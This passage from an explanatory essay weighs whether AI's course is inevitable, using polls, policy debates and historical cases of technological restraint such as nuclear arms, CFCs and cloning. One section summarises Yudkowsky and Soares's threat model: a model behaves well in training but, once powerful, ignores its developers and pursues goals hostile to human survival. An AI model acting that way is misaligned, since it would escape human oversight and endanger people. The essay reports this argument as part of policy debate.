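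The belief that those in power won't act is better supported. In February 2026, 67% of Americans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Much of this distrust depends on who governs. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government on AI. By 2026, under a Republican, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. A change of president should have made little difference if people thought AI was beyond anyone's control.

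In Britain, 85% of the people Stone surveyed wanted stronger laws on AI, but 80% distrusted the government's ability to control it. The survey question alone doesn't show whether they thought the government was unable to act or unwilling. Stone concludes from the focus groups that people think the government is competent to act but too close to the industry. Rory, a clinician in the health service, said Labour had "a position that was written by the tech industry".

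Some of this feeling is older than AI. Ipsos' *Democratic disconnect?* (2025), a study of powerlessness in Britain with some figures going back to the 1980s, found that the public had never felt much more powerful than it does now. A person who says "there's nothing I can do about AI" might say the same about water companies or the local council. Pollsters could test this by asking the same people about all three.

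### Why giving up can be reasonable

One person has very little influence over AI. Cancelling a $20 monthly subscription reduces a company's revenue by $240 a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year in 2025, over 20 million times as much. Campaigning for a new law has better prospects, but it takes up free time, and the law would protect people whether or not they helped. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, even if they all want the law.

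Refusing to use AI can also put people at a disadvantage. An employee whose colleagues write reports twice as fast may look slow, and a student who works without AI may get lower marks than classmates who use it. *For the Moment, I Am Not Scrolling*, a review of work on digital disengagement, argues that only a few people with wealth and social capital can live outside the digital world. Partial refusal is more common. In another study, King's College London found that over 40% of people limited their use of AI, most often because of concerns about privacy, security and compliance.

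Some uses of AI give people no chance to refuse. Dionne, a jobseeker in one of Stone's focus groups, received a rejection before she had finished submitting her application. She assumed that software had turned her down, but she could not check. Flora, an employment lawyer in London, said that ordinary people had no reliable way to challenge such decisions in court.

Even people with money and authority worry about losing control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that 86% of business owners and senior executives in one pollster's research wanted full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models to be a priority. They can hire lawyers and choose between suppliers, but an applicant like Dionne usually can't, so it is reasonable for her to save her energy for the next application.

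### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

People who build AI are resigned in their own way. They may admit that AI is dangerous, but they argue that if they held back, someone worse would develop it instead. In 2023 Altman said that citizens of liberal democracies should cheer for OpenAI to succeed rather than authoritarian governments. Brad Smith of Microsoft argued that the United States could not risk slowing down in case China raced ahead. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* contrasted both arguments with a poll in which 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

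The argument has some force, because the world may be less safe if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its customers and staff. But it holds only if the rival could build the same thing at about the same time and would be no more careful. A leading company weakens the argument by its own work, because its results show competitors what is possible and give their investors a reason to hurry.

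The belief can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies each get a benefit of 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance, as one company sees it, that its rival will slow down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. If each company thinks the chance is one half, both will race and get 2 instead of the 4 they would have had by slowing down together, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

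These numbers are only an illustration, and expectations do not always matter so much. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better by racing, whatever it expected its rival to do. More trust would not help then, and the companies would need an enforceable agreement. An executive who says "someone else will build it" may be describing either situation, but a change in expectations could be enough only in the first.

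The public has not always accepted the argument. In September 2023, pollsters asked 1,118 Americans, in five different ways, whether it is better for America to have superintelligence than for China to have it. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that a majority rejected the claim each time. By September 2026, most people in the CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, although many also wanted to slow it down. These wishes are compatible if America is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead, or if China slows down too. Altman had also changed his position. The Blaze reported that he now agreed with Amodei and Elon Musk that it was time to pace AI development, meaning to slow it deliberately so that safety work can keep up.

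### The belief that doom is certain

In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Someone convinced that disaster is coming may see no point in working on safety or voting for a candidate who wants regulation. If enough capable people reason this way, they leave the decisions to people who are less worried, and the disaster becomes more likely. This is why Amodei called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling.

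A high risk is not by itself a reason to give up. A law that reduced the chance of catastrophe from 90% to 89% would prevent as much expected harm as one that reduced it from 10% to 9%. Effort is pointless only if nothing can change the odds, and nobody has shown that. Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, has spent years arguing for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. He is pessimistic about what will happen if companies continue, which gives him a reason to try to stop them.

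A less extreme form of fatalism holds that governments would fail to act even after a disaster. The Guardian columnist Timothy Garton Ash asked whether an AI catastrophe on the scale of Hiroshima would drive humankind to protect itself, and concluded that it probably would not. A reply in Social Europe objects that he looked for safeguards in treaties and agreements among elites but overlooked the public and its leverage. It cites a European survey in which public opinion was ahead of the debate about AI. However, public opinion alone does not give people leverage, because politicians can ignore it when they face no consequences for doing so.

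### What resignation leaves out

Opinions about AI are widely shared but often weakly held. When Stone's survey asked British voters which issues mattered most to them, AI was in the low single digits, far behind the cost of living at 29%. That helps explain why a government can ignore a demand that 85% of people share. Politicians' inaction may therefore have an ordinary political cause, which could change if voters began to care more.

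Opposition can also grow quickly when it concerns a particular decision. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and early summer 2026. Most of the same people answered both times, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the increase. Their view of AI's overall impact on the country hardly changed. A data centre is easier to oppose than AI in general because it is built in a particular place and needs permission.

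The calculation about the cancelled subscription is correct, but it treats people only as customers. Dionne could not have protected herself by boycotting hiring software. A law requiring employers to disclose that they use it and to let a person review rejections would protect her and applicants who had never heard of the campaign for the law. Chioma, a policy researcher in another of Stone's groups, said that giving up on rules "would be surrender." She argued that people who distrust the government should demand that it become capable of making rules, because nobody else can make them.

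Others may also mistake resigned people's behaviour for approval. According to Pew, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Those users include enthusiasts as well as people who started because their employer expected it, but an executive or minister who looks only at the total could reasonably conclude that the public is coming round to AI.

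## The view that people can still shape the outcome

Those who believe people can still change the course of AI disagree about which parts of it can be changed. Some want to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Others expect it to arrive and hope to influence which technologies come first, what kind of AI companies build, or who receives the gains. Evidence for one of these positions may not support another. For example, a country could tax AI profits effectively and still be unable to stop a foreign company from training a dangerous model.

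### Stopping superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for stopping in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well, and nobody can yet read its goals from those numbers. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave once it was powerful enough to ignore its developers. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence built this way would almost certainly pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and that nobody would get a second attempt. Since the danger would be the same whichever company built it, they want a treaty that binds every country and lets governments monitor the advanced chips needed for training.

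Links' *The silent bomb* reports that tens of thousands of people, including leading scientists, have signed the Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for lifting the ban and scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. Signatories don't have to believe that disaster is nearly certain, only that companies should prove safety first.

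Mechanize's founders would answer that no country can forgo a technology that gives it an overwhelming advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply: a machine that kills its owners gives them no advantage. A government that believed this would not want to win the race, but those with the most to gain from AI have the strongest motive to doubt it.

A ban on superintelligence also needs to define it. Companies improve general-purpose models step by step, and there is no agreed test for when one becomes superintelligent. Legislators who want a ban, as some in the US Congress now do, could limit computing power instead, but they would have to lower the limit whenever researchers learned to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

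### Steering and the order of inventions

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published in April 2025, Amodei wrote of AI, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called progress in the underlying technology inexorable, but thought people could change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and the way AI reaches society. He wanted interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to mature before models became overwhelmingly powerful. By September 2026 he also wanted to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

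In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means deliberately changing the order of inventions by speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. Even someone who thinks every technology will arrive eventually can accept this idea, because it requires only that the order can vary.

Suppose that in four years criminals will have software that breaks into hospital networks, and that in six years hospitals will have software that reliably keeps them out. The criminals would then have the advantage for two years. Engineers could close that gap by finishing the defence two years sooner, or governments could do so by delaying the attack software for two years. Speeding up everything is less useful. If both technologies arrive in half the time, the gap shrinks to one year, but it starts two years earlier, so hospitals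 have less time to prepare.

Drago relies on this idea in his reply to Mechanize. He accepts that nobody could have built defences against computer attacks before there were networks to attack, but sees no reason why attacks must come before defences. His examples include renewable energy, which governments subsidised before it could compete, and the Apollo programme, which gave makers of integrated circuits an early market. Both show that governments can make a technology develop sooner, but they are weaker evidence that doing so holds back the harmful alternative, since people still burn a great deal of coal.

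Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into a programme in 2023 and called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants inventors to concentrate on technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. Much of this work can proceed even if nobody has the authority to forbid a technology. But it helps only where a defence is possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares think there is no defence against a superintelligence. It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. For example, a hospital can use software that finds security holes to protect itself, but attackers can use the same software to break in if the hospital hasn't run it first.

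### Choosing the kind of AI

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are more concerned with what AI is for. In a Prospect magazine article quoted on MIT's website, Acemoglu complained that most discussions of powerful AI leave out the word "choice". *Power and Progress*, his 2023 book with Johnson, makes the argument at greater length and distinguishes what the average worker produces from what one more worker would add.

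Acemoglu and Johnson argue that inventors and employers can pursue technology that lets fewer workers do the same work or technology that lets workers do new things, and that the choice depends on who has power. If a new machine lets two factory workers produce what ten did before, output per worker rises fivefold, but the owner has no new reason to hire anybody, so wages need not rise. If the owner instead buys tools that let all ten workers make something they couldn't make before, an eleventh worker becomes worth hiring and employers have to compete for people. In the first decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution, output grew while most workers' wages hardly did. In their account, wages improved after workers gained political influence and new industries created new kinds of work.

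In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger from AI comes from combining high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can excel at that task without being able to do anything else or act autonomously. Aguirre wants governments to prevent the combination by limiting computing power and imposing strict legal liability, while leaving companies free to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties.

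His proposal would give up much less than a general halt, but the AI agents companies already sell come fairly close to the combination he wants to prevent. Governments adopting his plan now would have to cap or withdraw products people use, which is harder than banning ones nobody has built.

### Assisting workers or replacing them

Barnett and the other founders of Mechanize use the example of cleaning robots to argue that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. They accept that AI will mostly assist workers at first, because it can't yet do everything, but they expect that phase to end.

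Drago answers that money does not reliably buy progress in AI, because so few researchers can advance it. He cites a researcher who turned down a billion dollars from Meta, which then reportedly raised its offer by half a billion. If enough such people chose to build assistive tools, those tools would improve faster. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, goes further, arguing that some AI workers are geopolitical actors. Reis does not think governance alone will be enough, because states often have reasons to rely on powerful companies instead of constraining them.

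But talented researchers may lose this influence as AI does more of the research, because a company then loses less when one of them refuses to take part. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

Drago also expects strong demand for tools that help people keep their jobs. He calls this a countermarket, in which one technology creates demand for another that offsets its harms. Individual workers greatly outnumber the large firms that want to automate, so companies that sell to workers can test and improve their products faster. Products also tend to get cheaper, as solar panels did, when makers sell more of them and learn from experience. Drago would start with AI models that serve a single user, cheap models that small businesses can run themselves, and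 very capable tools for particular fields. He admits that this market depends on people having wages to spend. If too many people lose their jobs first, assistive tools may never catch up with automation.

Drago has a commercial interest in being right, as Mechanize does, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that serves individual users.

Their disagreement depends on how often an AI makes mistakes that a person would avoid, and how much those mistakes cost. In an invented example, an insurance clerk with an AI assistant costs $42 an hour and settles 14 claims an hour, which is $3 a claim. An AI agent working alone costs 50 cents a claim, but in one claim out of 20 it makes a mistake that the clerk would have avoided. Replacing the clerk saves $2.50 a claim, so the insurer has a financial reason to keep her only if the average mistake costs more than $50 (2.50 ÷ 0.05).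 If the agent improves until it makes one such mistake in 100 claims, the average mistake has to cost more than $250.

Drago therefore has to show that people will keep adding something employers or customers will pay for, even as agents become cheaper and better. Clerks might prevent expensive errors, for instance, or customers might insist on dealing with a person. Showing that assistive tools will improve isn't enough, because the same advances will probably improve the agents too. Barnett and colleagues have to show that the human contribution shrinks to almost nothing in almost every job, not only in easy cases such as cleaning rooms.

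They also have to show that governments won't change the calculation. If a court made insurers pay heavily for wrongly refusing claims, each mistake would cost more, and lower payroll taxes would make the clerk cheaper to employ. IPPR, a British think tank, wants the government to change taxes and subsidies so that firms gain more from raising workers' productivity than from automating their jobs. If many countries did this, assistive tools could remain competitive in jobs where the difference in cost was small, but a tax change would hardly matter where an agent did equally good work for a hundredth of the price.

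Since the two essays appeared, AI has developed in the direction Barnett and colleagues expected. Drago could still cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had called existing agents "slop", but a year later agents often finish a full day's software work on their own. This is weaker evidence about jobs where success is harder to check. Drago says he cannot guarantee that his approach will work, and that Mechanize cannot guarantee the opposite.

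### Choosing who benefits

In its 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) urged governments to stop trying to predict how AI will replace people and to look for ways the two can work together. UNDP was especially worried about poorer countries, because automation and trade disputes are making it harder to escape poverty through factory jobs and exports, as many countries have done.

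UNDP wants governments to favour AI that makes workers more productive, steer research towards socially useful products, and invest in education and health. It warns against what Acemoglu calls "so-so" AI, which eliminates jobs without raising productivity. It cites evidence that AI improves the performance of newly hired call-centre workers more than that of experienced ones, which suggests that AI can help beginners into work. In its survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, 61% expected AI to augment their jobs and 51% expected it to automate them, with many expecting both.

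These recommendations depend on a prediction about the technology, although UNDP advises against predictions. It wrote that there will always be activities that people do better than machines, or that societies prefer people to do. Elsewhere, UNDP argues that full automation of many decisions is impossible or undesirable because someone will always have to consider when a decision needs human judgement. Societies can decide that a person should judge a criminal case, but reserving some decisions for people doesn't guarantee enough paid work for everyone. UNDP also calls for strong social protection, which would matter much more if its prediction were wrong.

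### Who "we" are

Juan Grigera, who studies technology and development at King's College London, makes the most direct criticism of UNDP's position. King's Global Affairs' *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (2026) summarises his argument. Grigera credits UNDP with no longer treating technology as a force that changes the world regardless of what people want. His main objection is to the word "we", because a worker dismissed by an algorithm has no part in the choice, and neither does a civilian in a war where AI picks the targets.

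Grigera also found that the report mentions AI about ten times a page and makes it the grammatical subject about twice a page, with verbs such as "surge", "promise" and "reshape". The report mentions the companies that design and finance AI only in passing. Yet according to figures that UNDP itself cites, one company makes 92% of the chips used for training AI, and three companies hold 67% of the cloud computing market. Leo Marx's complaint about the cotton-picking machine thus applies even to a report that UNDP wrote to oppose determinism.

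In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traces a similar change in official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but in 2023 it changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives". By July 2026 a UN scientific panel was describing systems that "perceive, learn and act", and its definition mentioned neither objectives nor people. The 2023 wording has a technical justification, because a trained model can acquire goals that nobody specified, but a company still decided to train and release that model.

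Grigera's criticism is a little harsh on UNDP, which admits that "only a handful of voices" have power over AI and that few people have much direct say. In *Where the AI arc bends*, UNDP explains that human agency works through institutions, incentives and investment. But its main recommendations are for policymakers and societies in general, and they include little about which companies would resist or who could make them comply.

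Grigera's point about the word "augmentation" is more damaging because it also affects Drago's argument. An architect who tests designs with AI has more freedom to decide how to work, while a council officer who now approves machine-written replies to residents instead of writing them has less. Both still have jobs, and UNDP could count both as augmented. UNDP's favourite example is radiology, where demand for staff has stayed high, but Grigera attributes this to staff shortages and limits on training places. He also cites a study that found more burnout among radiologists who use AI. The busiest departments may be the keenest to adopt AI, so the study doesn't prove that AI causes burnout, but it is a reason to ask what AI-assisted jobs are like.

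According to the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026), Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling argue that power over technological choices lies mainly with interests that find it convenient for technology to look predetermined. They want researchers to reveal those interests, governments to support a wider range of technologies, and the public to take more part in decisions. Technology could still be predetermined even if that view is convenient for those interests. The small number of companies also makes AI easier to regulate in one way, because a government that could control the leading chipmaker would have leverage over nearly every large developer, though citizens would benefit only if they could influence that government.

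The same question arises when company leaders propose restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but objects to the "we" in the title of Amodei's essay. He believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't want the industry to design its own rules. The industry also couldn't act alone. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that the heads of rival companies supported Amodei, but Donald Trump and Xi Jinping rejected his proposal.

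"It is up to us" can hide people's lack of power as thoroughly as "it is inevitable" does. Suppose a freight company buys driverless trucks and dismisses its drivers. Its managers could say that the trucks were bound to come, which would make nobody responsible, or that society chose them, which would make everybody responsible, including the drivers. Either way, the managers avoid explaining why they bought the trucks when they did and what they offered the drivers they dismissed.

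Phrases of this kind are common. The United Nations University discussed UNDP's report under the heading "The Choice Is Ours" and wrote that AI's path depends on the choices "we" make about trust, capability and cooperation. This does not tell Theusch, the truck driver in Minnesota, about any decision he can take part in. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* is more helpful because it names corporations, governments and civil society as the ones who choose, and asks who benefits and who loses.

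Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, observes that people can choose freely among the items on a screen while having very little influence over who decides what appears there. She proposes that before a school board signs a contract for an AI system, it should publish what data the system needs, who may use the data and who can suspend the system. The board should then give the people affected time to object, and explain which objections changed the contract. Parents would know whom to write to and when. The board could still ignore their objections, but it would have to do so publicly.

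### Refusing AI altogether

Masoumeh Iran Mansouri and David Bailey, of the University of Birmingham, doubt that better rules will be enough. In *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* (2025), they call AI "irredeemably harmful, seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation". They have little faith in the European Union's AI Act because technology companies lobbied heavily over the accompanying code of practice, and Meta refused to sign even the weakened version. The EU also plans to triple its data-processing capacity, which gives it a reason to relax rules that slow construction.

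They put more hope in boycotts, lawsuits, strikes and direct action. Protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless car by placing a traffic cone on it. In Chile, the community group Mosacat campaigned against a data centre because of the water it would use. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a commitment from the studios not to replace their work with AI.

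These cases are good evidence that people can contest particular uses of AI, but they don't show that AI is irredeemable. The screenwriters bargained over how AI would be used instead of rejecting it, and their agreement lets writers use it if the studio consents. A patient who recovers because AI helped find a drug would also have good reason to dispute that AI is irredeemable. People who refuse to discuss any use of AI may leave their employer to decide how it is used without them.

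The strike also shows how people without a say can gain one. A single screenwriter had almost no influence over how the studios used AI, but when thousands of screenwriters stopped work together, the studios had to negotiate. Grigera's *General Purpose, Specific Consequences* likewise criticises the assumption that employers who use AI to control workers always wear down their resistance. But the screenwriters could bargain because the studios still needed their scripts. A strike would do much less for people whose employer can already manage without them.

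## Have societies held back powerful technologies before?

The Hollywood screenwriters limited what a few studios could do with AI. Holding back a whole technology is harder. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, expect societies to succeed only if the technology has a good substitute or its advantages would come slowly. Countries that turned against nuclear power could still burn coal, oil and gas or build dams. Nuclear weapons had no substitute because they were far more destructive than any other weapon, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

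They also cite encryption. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a built-in back door for officials. The policy collapsed within five years because encryption software had spread worldwide over the internet.

The historical cases only partly fit this substitutes test. The test does not consider whether anyone can catch a government or company that cheats, or that people sometimes create new substitutes.

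### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that ten might have them by 1970 (Time, *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*). He thought 15 or 20 might have them by 1975, according to the history site Realtime1960s. Nine countries have them today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (2026).

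Comparing the outcome with Kennedy's forecast probably overstates how much restraint states showed, because he was arguing for a nuclear test ban treaty and had a reason to make the alternative sound frightening. A better measure is how many governments considered building a bomb and then did not. AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and notes that they abandoned most of them (*Paths Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it.

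The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is part of the explanation. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections, and in return they could get help with civilian nuclear power. Inspections were practical because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make these are large and hard to hide. The United States also promised to defend many countries with its own weapons. Politicians chose to make that promise, even if a determinist could fairly call it a substitute for having a bomb of one's own, which it probably was for West Germany and Japan.

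The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads by the time they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. According to one of these works, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same work argues that the 1968 treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

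Restraint thus did not prevent nuclear weapons from being built, but it greatly reduced the number of governments that have them. It may also have limited the weapons' size. The largest bomb ever exploded was tested in 1961, and later limits on testing probably discouraged larger ones, although generals also had less use for enormous bombs once missiles became accurate. This restraint is not secure, and SIPRI finds that states are again relying more on nuclear weapons after decades of efforts to reduce their number and role.

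### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and went on developing them, as AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes. By the substitutes test, these weapons should have been easy to give up, because the superpowers already had nuclear weapons, and a disease is hard to aim and may infect the army that releases it.

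It could do so because the convention had no system of inspections, and a laboratory that grows germs for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

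The convention had some effect, since no country now openly has a biological weapons programme. But the comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't fit the substitutes test well. Most governments gave up nuclear weapons under a system of inspections, even though these weapons had no equal, while the Soviet government kept biological weapons it hardly needed because nobody could check. The chance of detection seems to have mattered at least as much as the availability of substitutes.

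### Nuclear power and supersonic airliners

Nuclear power fits the test much better. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. No reactor begun in the US after 1978 was completed until the one that opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium, which led to a decision to close every nuclear plant in the country.

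AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains how such restraint can reinforce itself. Regulators get the blame if a reactor they approved fails but little credit if it runs safely, so they have a reason to keep tightening the rules. The group estimates that safety oversight made nuclear plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer of them and had less chance to learn how to build them well.

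The lost practice matters because the cost of many technologies falls by a roughly constant percentage each time their total output doubles. At 20% per doubling, ten doublings cut the cost to about 11% of the original (0.8¹⁰). An industry that stops building stops getting these reductions. The cost of nuclear power fell this way until about 1970, and countries today still build reactor types that engineers developed before then.

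Besides regulation, slower growth in electricity demand after the 1973 oil crisis also held back nuclear power, as did high interest rates, which were ruinous for projects that took a decade to finish. It is not clear that this restraint was wise. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the cost of forgoing nuclear power at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives lost. People who want to slow AI often cite nuclear power as a success, but the public may have restrained the safer of two technologies.

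Supersonic airliners are a weaker example. In a social media thread arguing that AI is not inevitable, Thierry (2026) uses them to answer the claim that too much money is at stake to stop. Congress cut off funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the United States banned supersonic passenger flights over land because of the noise. The ban has lasted 53 years, and officials are only now easing it for quieter aircraft. But Britain and France still built Concorde, which used so much fuel that only 14 ever entered airline service. The ban closed off valuable routes, such as New York to Los Angeles, but even without it, most passengers would probably have chosen a cheaper ticket on an ordinary jet.

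### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

In 1974, biologists who had just learned to splice DNA from one species into another paused some of their own experiments because they feared creating a dangerous organism. The following year, they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California and resumed the work. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, soon required laboratories to follow similar rules or risk losing their grants.

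Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for this work. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how, in 1976, the city appointed a board of ordinary citizens, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research, with safeguards similar to those the scientists had recommended. Observer credits these clear rules with attracting the biotechnology companies now clustered there. Many of them would surely have come anyway to be near Harvard and MIT, but the rules evidently did not keep them away.

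The scientists gave up little by pausing, because few laboratories could do the experiments and no company yet sold a product that depended on them. The pause changed how biologists worked but delayed the technology only briefly. By 1978, researchers had made human insulin in bacteria.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and dozens of countries have since banned human cloning. Thirty years later, there is still no credible report of a cloned human. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds the restraint across human genetic engineering remarkable because countries have held back without any explicit agreement, even though the technology could make them more competitive.

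The slow payoff that Barnett and colleagues point to is a good explanation, since a government that cloned its best soldiers would have to wait almost twenty years for them to grow up. Detection is too poor to have held people back. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed in 2018 that he had edited the genes of human embryos, twin girls had already been born. A Chinese court sent him to prison only afterward. The main restraint is probably that most scientists consider such work disgraceful and few people need it enough to risk their careers.

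### Replacing a technology instead of only forbidding it

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays all over the world. In 1974 chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later agreed to end it almost entirely. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

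CFCs were profitable and in daily use, so there was a strong incentive to keep making and using them. When the warnings began, some uses had no good substitute. Chemical companies developed many of the substitutes because they expected governments to restrict CFCs. The Montreal Protocol also limited trade with countries that hadn't joined, and richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. Violations can be detected by measuring CFCs in the air. When monitoring stations picked up unexpected emissions in the 2010s, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon after they published their findings.

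Drago cites renewable energy subsidies as a model for AI, and they did not require a ban. Each new factory and wind farm lowered costs through the kind of learning from experience that the nuclear industry had lost. Cheap wind and solar power also makes coal easier to restrict, since voters will more readily accept limits on it when they have another source of electricity.

In both cases, people who wanted to restrain a harmful technology did not have to wait for a substitute to appear. Barnett and colleagues treat the lack of substitutes as a fact about a technology, but governments and engineers can also try to develop them.

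| Technology | Main restraint | What changed | Incentive to go ahead | How to detect violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Consequences: far fewer nuclear states | Very strong | Inspections of large plants |
| Biological weapons | Convention, 1972 | Form: open programmes ended, a secret one grew | Moderate | Very difficult |
| Nuclear power | US rules from the 1970s, Italy 1987, Germany 2011 | Timing and scale | Strong, but with substitutes | Easy |
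| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' pause, 1974 to 1975 | Form: safer laboratories | Mostly scientific | Few laboratories, dependent on grants |
| Human cloning and gene editing of embryos | National bans | Arrival of cloning, so far | Weak and slow | Difficult before a birth |
| CFCs | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Form: other chemicals replaced them | Strong | Measurements of the air |
| Supersonic airliners | US funding cut 1971, overland ban 1973 | Form: routes mostly over sea | Weak | Anyone can hear the boom |
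| Renewable energy | Subsidies, no ban | Timing: competitive sooner | Weak at first | No rule to break |

### What a list of cases can prove

The two main surveys of restraint cover many more technologies than these. Grace wrote hers because people worried about AI seemed to think that slowing a technology was radical and unheard of. She listed about ten areas where she guessed that concern about safety or ethics had slowed something valuable, including fracking, genetically modified food and medical research. For example, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

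Grace also gave an example of a delay that had nothing to do with caution. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. If demand automatically produced technology, someone would have developed penicillin sooner. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think, and that people make real choices in spite of them.

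Maas has collected even more cases. He said his longlist held about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more analysis. Some of these technologies were delayed for centuries. English investors, for instance, neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

A sceptic can object that anyone who looks for examples of restraint will find some. The lists of simultaneous inventions have the same flaw, and Barnett and his co-founders also chose their examples by hand. One solid case is enough to refute the claim that restraint never works, but even 160 cases can't show how likely it is to work next time. To learn how often restraint works, someone would have to start with every valuable technology that people seriously feared and count both the successes and the failures. No survey has done that.

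Many entries may not be cases of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries then stored too little energy for long journeys. He acknowledges that motives are hard to untangle, and that people held back out of genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. In others, they held back because of the expense or political infighting that had little to do with safety. Grace also wonders whether some weapons on her list "just aren't useful".

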